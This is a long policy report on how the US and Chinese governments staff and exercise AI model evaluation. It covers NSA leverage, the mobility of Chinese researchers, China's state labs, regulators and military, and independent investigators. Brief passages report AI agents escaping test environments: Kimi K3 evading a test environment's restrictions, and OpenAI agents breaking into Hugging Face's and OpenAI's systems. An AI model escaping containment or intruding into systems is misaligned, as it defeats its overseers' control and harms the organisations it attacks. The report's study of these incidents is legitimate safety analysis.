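| Technical staff | Many departures in 2025; several senior posts reportedly empty | Large mathematical and cyber staff, not broken down publicly |
| Access to models | As a customer, under contract | Tests unreleased models; companies report findings to it |
| Money | Contracts of up to $200 million with each of four developers | Classified budget |
| Legal power | Can cancel contracts; the defense secretary can exclude suppliers | Decides which models the June 2 order covers; its power to stop research is unclear |
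| Independence | Part of the Pentagon; depends on the companies it buys from | Part of the Pentagon; both breaks and protects codes |

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them, but this overlooks CAISSI, whose testers helped to reject Anthropic's first repairs to Fable in June. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after NSA scrutiny, which resembles a secret system of regulation. If he is right, the NSA's influence extends well beyond cryptography, but outsiders cannot check how good its judgments are.

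### Whether expertise gave the agency leverage

The NSA seems to have got, by asking, much of what the Pentagon failed to get from Anthropic by making threats. The NSA's expertise partly explains this, because it gave the companies a practical reason to cooperate. A developer that reports a weakness in encryption needs someone who can judge whether the attack would work in practice, which systems it would endanger and how quickly those systems can be changed, and the NSA could do all of this.

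In a precedent from the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful new method of attack while designing the cipher that became the US government's standard. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. The NSA already knew about the method, so it could judge what publication would reveal. Academics rediscovered the method around 1990.

But the two cases from 2026 are a poor test of expertise. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow uses that the company considered wrong. The NSA wanted companies to withhold discoveries that the companies had their own reasons to guard, since they also rely on encryption. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about code breaking. The companies also knew from June that an informal request could become a legal order.

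The joint statement suggests that the companies were less content than Altman sounded. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies probably accepted the NSA's view of the danger because of the agency's expertise, but the government's power better explains why they stopped work they thought should continue.

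The agency had expert mathematicians in the 1990s too, when the government tried and failed to control strong encryption, which programmers anywhere could write and copy. Today only a few companies have the most capable models, so a request to three of them is much more effective. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would still fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind, and Anthropic's pause had already lost nearly two months, one of Reuters' sources said. If the American lead is six to eight months, as CAISSI estimates, the same pause would use up a quarter to a third of it.

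The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because an agency that learns of a new weakness first can either warn the public or keep it secret to spy on others. In 2014, NIST withdrew a method for generating random numbers after documents leaked by Edward Snowden raised suspicions that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. Nobody has shown that the agency is holding back a weakness now, and its December warning suggests that it isn't. A company or an allied government would still have reason to want a second opinion from experts who don't work for a spy agency.

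The NSA also learned of the new weaknesses from the companies. Its mathematicians can judge a proof, but they can't see what a developer's models are working on unless the developer shows them. Enforcing a pause would require people who can read the companies' research records and recognize a disguised attempt to break a code. The proposed clearances would make such people scarcer in the companies as well, because foreign researchers would need exemptions or have to leave the work to Americans.

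## Where China's leading AI researchers work

In 2019, most leading AI researchers who had gone to university in China worked in American companies and universities. By 2025, about two-thirds worked in China. The evidence for this change is good, but the split between Chinese companies and universities is less certain.

### Counting conference authors

The best-known figures come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, first published in 2020 by MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It defines elite researchers as people with papers at NeurIPS, a conference that usually accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the study using the 2022 conference. MacroPolo looked up where each author in a sample had earned a first degree, gone to graduate school and found work. It used the country of the first degree as a proxy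 for nationality, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston counts as American.

MacroPolo (2019), which describes an earlier version of the method, assigns each employer to the country where it has its headquarters. A researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing therefore counts as working for an American employer.

In March 2026, The Economist applied the method to a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors. The table combines its results with the earlier ones, some of which come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). "Employers" here includes universities.

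| NeurIPS | Authors with a first degree from China | Share of those who remained in China | All authors with Chinese employers | All authors with American employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | about a third | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | about 50% | 68% | about 37% | 32% |

China gained more from keeping its graduates than from producing more of them. In 2025, Chinese graduates made up 50% of all authors and 68% of them stayed in China, so those who stayed made up about 34% of all authors. If only a third had stayed, as in 2019, that share would have been about 17%.

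About 35% of authors at American institutions in 2025 had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one. This implies that roughly 22% of all Chinese-trained authors worked in the United States, compared with 56% in 2019. About a tenth worked in countries other than China and the United States.

Counting researchers by their NeurIPS papers probably overstates China's strength. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies publish more openly than American frontier developers do. The count includes a doctoral student at Tsinghua University with one accepted paper but omits a researcher at OpenAI who publishes nothing. The group counted has also become much larger, since NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, up from 1,428 in 2019.

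The trend was similar under a stricter definition, at least up to 2022. Among roughly the top 2% of authors, the share originally from China rose from about a tenth in 2019 to 26% in 2022, just behind the American share of 28%, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). But the United States was still by far the most common place for this group to work.

The newest count, from the research center Carnegie China, also shows more elite researchers now working in China than in the United States, with Peking and Tsinghua universities at the top of the list of employers (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

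### Whether researchers in the United States have stayed

China's gains mostly did not come from researchers leaving American jobs. The original tracker, which Sheehan had worked on, sampled 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, including 100 who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. Six years later, Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 of those 100 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese ones and three in other countries.

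Of those who stayed, 41 worked for US companies, 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdocs. More than half of those at companies worked for one of seven large technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Of the ten who went to China, two founded startups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors.

The return rate seems low for a period that included the pandemic, visa delays and the prosecution of several Chinese scientists in the United States. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

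But all 100 had reached the United States by 2019, when moving there was easier and China had fewer good jobs. Students who finished doctorates in America in 2025 may choose differently. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. That figure includes people who went home straight after graduating and people who had studied in Europe or Singapore, so it doesn't contradict the 10% in the smaller study.

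The larger change is that fewer people leave China in the first place. About three-fifths of the Chinese-trained authors in 2025 had stayed in China for graduate school. American policy may have encouraged this. The Economist reports that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China.

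### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Conference counts give little information about who builds China's best models. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model surprised American developers in January 2025, puts long lists of names on its papers, which makes this easier to study. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the people credited on the company's first five papers.

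Zegart and Johnston looked up 223 names in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications that builds a profile of each author from the institutions listed on their papers each year. They found profiles for 211 people, 201 of them with at least one known institution, and wrote software to turn the profiles into career paths.

Of the 201 authors, 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for a single year. Twenty authors had direct links to Peking University, 18 to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 16 to Tsinghua.

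In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two papers and brought the number of authors to 356. The share who had only ever been at Chinese institutions hardly changed, at 145 of 271, or 53.5%. Eighty had some American affiliation, and they averaged more citations than the rest.

Some of the foreign experience counted in these numbers probably belongs to other people, because many Chinese researchers share a name and OpenAlex can merge their records. The American institutions in the 2025 study include a fuel cell manufacturer, a charity for infants and Pfizer. The study lists fifteen authors with current American affiliations, among them Boston Children's Hospital. It also records Wenfeng Liang as moving back and forth between China and the United States, but DeepSeek's founder of that name studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in Hangzhou, where he ran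 a hedge fund.

The opposite error is also possible, because someone who took a master's degree in London without publishing anything would look like a person who had never left China. But a visiting student may have an American affiliation without an American degree. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to R1 had a degree from outside China.

The author lists also include people who aren't researchers. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 148 people for research and engineering, 30 for labeling data and 17 for business and compliance. The papers don't show who had the important ideas, although the R1 paper marks 18 people as core contributors.

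Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers who then take their skills home. Most of the DeepSeek authors with American experience did end up in China, but a sample of people who worked for a Chinese company would show this even if few researchers returned overall, because it leaves out those who, for example, went to Stanford and then joined Google. A study of how many people return has to start with everyone who left. Sheehan and Zhuang did this and found that one in ten had returned.

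The study is more convincing evidence that China can train such people by itself. Even if a fair number of the profiles are wrong, a large part of DeepSeek's staff trained at Chinese universities. Some of DeepSeek's competitors have leaders who trained or worked in the United States, so Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates the case when it describes China's frontier AI as the work of people who never left the country.

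### The main companies and their universities

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is the clearest example. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, he founded the company in China in 2023, and it has since raised more than a billion dollars.

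Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, came out of a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua in 2019. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, helped found it and became its chief scientist. Some American professors hold similar dual posts, but Tang's company now trains models that the US government considers worth testing.

The large internet companies also work with universities. In 2017 Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, set up a joint research institute with Zhejiang University, also in Hangzhou. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a joint laboratory with Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and Tencent developed a machine learning platform called Angel with Peking University. In a joint laboratory, a doctoral student can work on a company's problem using its chips while still enrolled at the university.

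These ties make it hard to classify researchers as working for a company or a university. A paper that Tang writes with his students may appear under Tsinghua's name even if the work also helps Zhipu. In the DeepSeek study, too, nearly all the institutions in the researchers' profiles are universities and research institutes, although all the researchers had contributed to the company's models.

People also move between the companies, so a name on a paper is weak evidence of where someone works a year later. Luo Fuli, one of the 31 people credited on all of DeepSeek's first five papers, announced in November 2025 that she had joined the phone and car maker Xiaomi.

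### Pay and recruitment from abroad

China has no published equivalent of the payroll study by Akcigit and colleagues, so there is no good measure of what its leading AI researchers earn. The state's offers are better documented. Under the Qiming Plan, a program to bring talented researchers back, salaries exceed 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), according to The Economist. Recruits also get generous research grants and help with housing.

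That is less than the $155,000 an average US professor earns, and about a thirteenth of what Anthropic spends on an average employee. Living costs are lower in most of China, and the grants may matter more than the salary to someone who wants to run a laboratory. Still, the salary can't be meant to compete with pay at American frontier developers. Chinese companies presumably offer their best people much more than the plan does.

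Two of those companies made prominent hires from American developers in 2025. Wu Yonghui left Google after about 17 years to lead research at ByteDance's AI group, Seed. Yao Shunyu, a Tsinghua graduate with a doctorate from Princeton, left OpenAI, and Tencent named him its chief AI scientist that December. Both companies could offer a large team and many chips, which a Chinese university would have struggled to match.

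Researchers who had recently moved back to China told The Economist that the job market, interesting work and being near their families had outweighed the drawbacks. Some still thought the United States had the better research environment, and some complained of long hours and fierce competition at Chinese firms.

China has had much less success recruiting researchers who have no family there. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large grants to foreigners, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire from abroad. Yet for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Even if China keeps nearly all its own graduates, it is still recruiting from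 one country, while American employers recruit from many.

### Whether universities keep more of the best people

Chinese universities appear to hold on to leading researchers better than American ones do. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analyzed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 for the AI World project. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua came first in the project's ranking of authors' affiliations, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, with no American university in the top four.

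Much of this difference may come from students. The data firm Digital Science, cited by The Economist, classes 47% of China's active AI researchers as students, compared with about 30% in the West. A student who writes a paper at Tsinghua and joins ByteDance the following year counts toward the university's total. The same happens in the United States, but a smaller share of researchers there are students.

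The right comparison would be between PhD graduates, but China has no public equivalent of the Taulbee Survey. Its universities publish yearly reports on their graduates' jobs, but these don't form a national series for AI. There is also no count of Chinese AI professors who left for companies to compare with Gofman and Jin's 211. The five professors and four company founders or executives among Sheehan and Zhuang's returnees are far too few to substitute for one.

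Computing power draws researchers to companies in both China and the United States. American export controls make the best chips scarcer in China, which should make jobs at the companies that own them even more attractive. Chinese companies also publish more than their American rivals, so a researcher gives up less by joining one. Companies probably attract people who want to build large models about as strongly in both countries. Chinese universities do seem to train more good researchers than American ones.

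### Travel limits on people the state does not employ

The Chinese government has long controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned firms, some of whom have to hand in their passports. It now places similar controls on AI staff at private companies.

China tightened its travel controls on AI talent in stages. Some private-sector AI engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not need permission. In 2025 officials advised top founders and researchers to avoid the United States, but did not forbid it. By May 2026 some people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad, according to a Bloomberg story published by ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like* (2026). Officials chose these people for their importance to the country rather than by rank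 or employer, and included startup founders and researchers as well as executives.

*怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relays a second Bloomberg report that in September the controls were extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips. A founder whose family has to stay in China is more likely to come back from a conference. According to the report, this is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the family of everyone on the list.

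Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. Nobody outside the government knows how many researchers need approval or how often officials refuse it.

Article 4 of a regulation published by the State Council (2026), China's cabinet, also allows ministries to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article limits bans for other offenses to between six months and three years, but sets no time limit for bans on these grounds. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but Article 6 lets them say nothing if notice could affect national security.

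Article 4 of China's travel restrictions, which took effect on September 15, applies to people who have broken a rule. For AI researchers, that makes it narrower than AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) suggested by calling the restrictions "sweeping." A DeepSeek engineer who has done nothing wrong still needs permission to attend a conference, but that requirement seems to rest instead on unpublished government instructions.

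The case of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, helps to explain the government's concern. Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion, and Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. Despite the company's move, the authorities also barred two of its founders from leaving China while they investigated, the Financial Times reported. Bloomberg's sources did not directly link the wider travel limits to Manus, but said that preventing leaks of technology was a central aim.

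The US government has no close equivalent. It uses export rules to control what American AI companies may share with foreigners, but it doesn't make private researchers ask permission to travel on holiday. China's government therefore has much more control over the movements of experts it does not employ. But keeping an engineer in Hangzhou does not let the government use that engineer's skills, so officials still need someone to test what a new DeepSeek model can do.

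The limits may also cause China to lose some of the people it wants. Bloomberg pointed out that engineers with international ambitions might leave early in their careers, before the government considers them important. A Chinese researcher at Google who gets an offer from Tencent now has to consider whether they, and their spouse or children, would be able to leave China again.

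## China's state laboratories, safety bodies and military

The Chinese government employs AI researchers in state-backed laboratories, ministry institutes, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Some of these researchers train very large models, unlike staff at CAISI and AISI. Most work outside the agency that decides whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

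| Body | Backed by | Trains large models | Tests models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Beijing's city government and the science ministry | Yes | Yes |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Guangdong province and Shenzhen | Yes, with companies | Unclear |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | The industry ministry | No sign of it | Yes |
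| Chinese Academy of Sciences | The central government | Some institutes do | Some institutes do |
| Military universities and academies | The PLA | Mostly adapt existing models, as far as outsiders can tell | Unclear |

It is unclear how many AI researchers any of these bodies employs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has tens of thousands of staff, but most work in other sciences.

### Laboratories that train their own models

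In February 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model with one trillion parameters. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), the model has 512 specialized parts called experts and uses eight of them on a given problem, so only about 22 billion parameters are active. The laboratory calls it the world's largest open-source model of its kind, but size alone doesn't make a model one of the most advanced.

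State-backed laboratories were more prominent in China's advanced AI a few years ago than they are now, though MERICS's *Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development* describes them as frontrunners. In 2021 one of them, BAAI, announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and was among the largest models in the world. The Chinese models that American and British government testers examined in 2026 came from three companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

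State laboratories can also help companies rather than compete with them. Peng Cheng Laboratory has a large supercomputer, and in 2021 it worked with Huawei and Baidu on language models that each had at least 200 billion parameters.

### Moves between the state and companies

The best-documented moves are from companies to the state. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was chief scientist of IBM's Watson group and later directed AI research at the online retailer JD.com. Conghui He, who leads projects at the laboratory, was a senior researcher at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, according to OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers*. His awards include two from the AI company SenseTime, which suggests he also worked for that company.

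A smaller institute in the city, which applies AI to science, also recruits from industry. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026) reports that 40% of the institute's team have engineering experience at leading technology companies and that the average age is 33. The institute offers recruits good computing resources and more freedom in their work. The source is a city government promoting its own institute, and the percentage doesn't show how large the team is.

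Knowledge also flows from state laboratories to companies. Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie led the Wu Dao project at BAAI, and Yang Zhilin worked on it before he founded Moonshot. Both men held several roles at once rather than simply leaving a state job for a company, and the companies gained much of the benefit.

A handful of names can't show whether the state keeps most of the people it trains.

### Tests by ministry institutes

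CAICT, a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024. In July 2025 it published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, focusing on the safety of the code they write. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

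Most of CAICT's published results don't name the models, so a hospital choosing a chatbot would often not know which to avoid. Some results are also hard to interpret. CAICT reported that harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200%, meaning they tripled, when testers tried to provoke them. But a rise from 1% to 3% would matter much less than one from 20% to 60%.

CAICT invites companies to register their models for testing and gives them certificates afterwards. An industry alliance helps persuade companies to take part. A company that expects a bad rating may be able to avoid testing by not registering, although CAICT can test a model with public weights without asking the company.

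In July 2026 another body under the ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and outside experts to help build a new AI safety benchmark. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre said existing frameworks were not good enough. The benchmark will cover 31 risks under six main headings, including content safety, privacy and fairness. None of the headings refers to a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons. The centre needs company engineers because they know how the models work, but this means companies will help write a test for their own products.

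### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Its Chinese name includes the word for "network", which is a more accurate description. It debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.

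Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association had no formal secretariat and that its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. The government supported it, but their exact relationship was unclear. Several groups had competed to become China's safety institute, and setting up the association as a network meant the government didn't have to choose between them.

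The association's main job is to represent China abroad. In July 2026 it organized a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including foreign diplomats, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). At the meeting, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing of frontier models.

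The association had not tested any models itself when Singer and colleagues studied it, and Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, reached the same conclusion. The association's members do the testing. Some of their tests look for answers that embarrass the government, while others check, for example, whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of members' evaluations is sometimes unclear. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, have also published a framework for managing frontier risks.

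Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing that is separate from the association. The institute also appears to test Chinese models.

The association lacks staff, but its leading figures are influential. Xue Lan, a policy expert at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is closely connected to the association. They were influential before it existed, so it is hard to tell what the association has added. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

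### How regulators check models before release

Under rules issued in 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) requires a safety assessment and a filing from any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice this covers most public chatbots and image generators. CAISSI and AISI lack the power to impose such requirements.

The company does the first round of testing itself, using the method in a 2024 document that ETO AGORA has translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. It must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

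Bit Wise describes the second stage in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The company submits its test report, test questions and list of blocked keywords. It then opens accounts that let the CAC's provincial office question the model before release. If officials don't like the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes several times.

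Some lawyers said the CAC had handed this testing to outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which. Sources also disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests or just forwarded documents to Beijing. It is therefore unclear how much of the testing the CAC's own technical staff do.

Companies told the Financial Times that many of the questions concerned politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. They said officials also looked at training data and safety procedures. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said the process took months.

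Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Zhang has written that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argues that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied, which makes registration a license in practice. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan on public chatbots. Nobody outside the CAC knows how many models have been held up, because the government announces only successful filings.

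The CAC's workload is heavy. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 446 services that completed the national process in 2025, or more than eight a week. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering thorough checks only for high-risk models.

A bigger weakness is that the process begins when a company wants to offer a service to the public. A developer that used a powerful model only internally, for instance to speed up its own research, would apparently not have to submit it.

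### From political content to dangerous abilities

A Chinese government safety framework revised in September 2025 covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of human control. The government issued a third version in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that guidelines from May tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior.

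Enforcement seems to lag behind. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that regulators still concentrate on information security and content, and that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance. According to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan, cited by ChinAI, China's frontier rules don't require regular red-teaming, or simulated attacks by testers. The rules depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems promptly.

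The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called in September for quickly building a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He presumably thought China did not already have one. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment, and the public learned of it from testing at Britain's AISI.

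### What the military buys

The PLA has its own universities and research academies, but outsiders can see its purchases more easily than its staff. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices, and checked some of the results by hand.

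Of the 15 suppliers with the most military contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense sector. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was among the leading suppliers, so some of the state's civilian researchers also work for the military. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were firms that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010.

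Most contracts were small. The 2,090 with a stated value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The Pentagon's agreements with three AI developers could be worth more than that total. This comparison understates China's spending because the Chinese figures exclude classified purchases. Some firms may also have state ties that they don't report.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 of the PLA's public requests for proposals from the same two years. In many of them, the PLA wanted results within three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments and prototypes. In one, it sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests are unusually specific about sensitive projects, probably because the PLA wanted to attract commercial firms that had never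 worked for it.

A request shows what a military unit wanted, but doesn't prove that anyone built it. Outsiders also can't easily check the examples, because the documents are no longer online.

The PLA also uses commercial language models. Reuters reviewed procurement records, patents and research papers and found DeepSeek's models mentioned in a dozen military tenders in 2025. In 2024, researchers, including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot they had built from Meta's freely downloadable Llama model. Using an open model like Llama lets the PLA avoid the dependence on a supplier that worries the Pentagon.

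### Complaints about technical staff

Chinese military writers are fairly open about problems with AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty of the 59 were by writers affiliated with the PLA or its academies, and 16 were from the defense industry. The writers worried about poor data, weak technical standards and insufficient testing of AI systems.

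Bresnick treated recommendations for future work as evidence of current weaknesses, since openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. This is sensible, but he may have counted some routine calls for more research as complaints. He also notes that the articles raise workforce problems, but he doesn't analyze them.

Other evidence about staff is more scattered. A Chinese article quoted in The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026) said that some units had put too little effort into training specialists and that troops without technical expertise could not use new weapons effectively. Defense One (2023) reported that educated recruits often complained that the PLA had no system for placing them in jobs that used their skills. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* lists a lack of talent among the main obstacles to using AI in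 command.

Most of these complaints concern people who operate equipment, so they are weak evidence about the PLA's AI researchers. They do fit a finding by Probasco and colleagues that the PLA wants AI systems that help commanders make decisions partly to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. Relying on such systems could make the shortage of experts more dangerous, since officers who lack experience are less able to notice when a system is wrong.

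The PLA seeks more specialists by recruiting students from technical courses at civilian colleges as noncommissioned officers, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *The Technical Backbone*. It is not known how many people in the PLA could evaluate a frontier model.

### Whether political control can replace experts

China's civilian system splits expertise and authority between different bodies.

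| | CAC | State laboratories and CAICT | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Unclear; reportedly uses outside testers | Can train or test large models; numbers unclear | No formal secretariat in 2025 |
| Access to models | Test accounts before public release | Open models and those that companies submit | Through its members |
| Money | Unclear | State backing; amounts unclear | Unclear |
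| Legal power | Can keep a public service offline | Cannot block a release | None |
| Independence | Answers to a Communist Party commission | Depend on the state; some work with companies they test | Backed by the government; exact status unclear |

Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar one in Washington. It says no Chinese body has clear responsibility for evaluating the risks of frontier AI.

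The party has other ways to influence companies besides the CAC's approval. Industry alliances have helped bring party officials and committees into the management of private firms, according to CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*. The government can also stop a company's leading researchers from traveling abroad.

This power works well when officials know what they want and can recognize it. An official with no training in computer science can read a chatbot's answer about Xi and decide whether it is acceptable. The CAC has made hundreds of services follow its political rules this way, apparently without a large staff of elite researchers. This is good evidence that a government can direct some of what AI companies do without such a staff.

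Officials find it much harder to direct a company on dangers they can't recognize. If a model describes how to make a toxin, only someone who knows the chemistry can say whether the method would work, and threatening the company doesn't give officials that knowledge. They could forbid all answers on the subject, but that would also block useful ones, and they still wouldn't know what the model could do once a user got around the restriction.

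Political power helps the Chinese state get access to AI companies. The CAC can insist on testing a public chatbot before release, while AISI needs the developer's consent. Beijing could probably also order a company to hand over training records or lend its engineers.

But pressure can make test results less reliable. A company that can't release its product until it passes has a strong reason to train the model on the kinds of questions officials ask, and the CAC's repeated rounds of testing let it do so. The model may then pass without being any safer in other respects. Engineers who fear punishment may also keep quiet about a problem the regulator hasn't found. A government can reduce both risks by using testers who write new questions and know where to look for problems.

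China already employs people who could do this, so it may need to reorganize more than recruit. One link between institutions is a group that writes AI safety standards. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs it, and the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a police ministry institute and a state center for evaluating information security, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The group can agree on how to test a model, but a standard doesn't give anyone the job of testing each new model or the power to stop its release.

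The security services may be doing more in secret. Chen, the state security minister, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure, so his ministry is following what the strongest models can do. Asia Society sees no sign that China's civilian laboratories have channels for testing models under classified conditions. It is unknown whether the ministry has its own testers.

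## Outside evaluators, borrowed experts and plans to fill the gap

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until about a week later.

Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behavior comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to analyze the incident, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

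### Three people and six days

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood went to OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away.

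OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13. Those dates left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems, which continued until July 19, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. They excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI had responded adequately.

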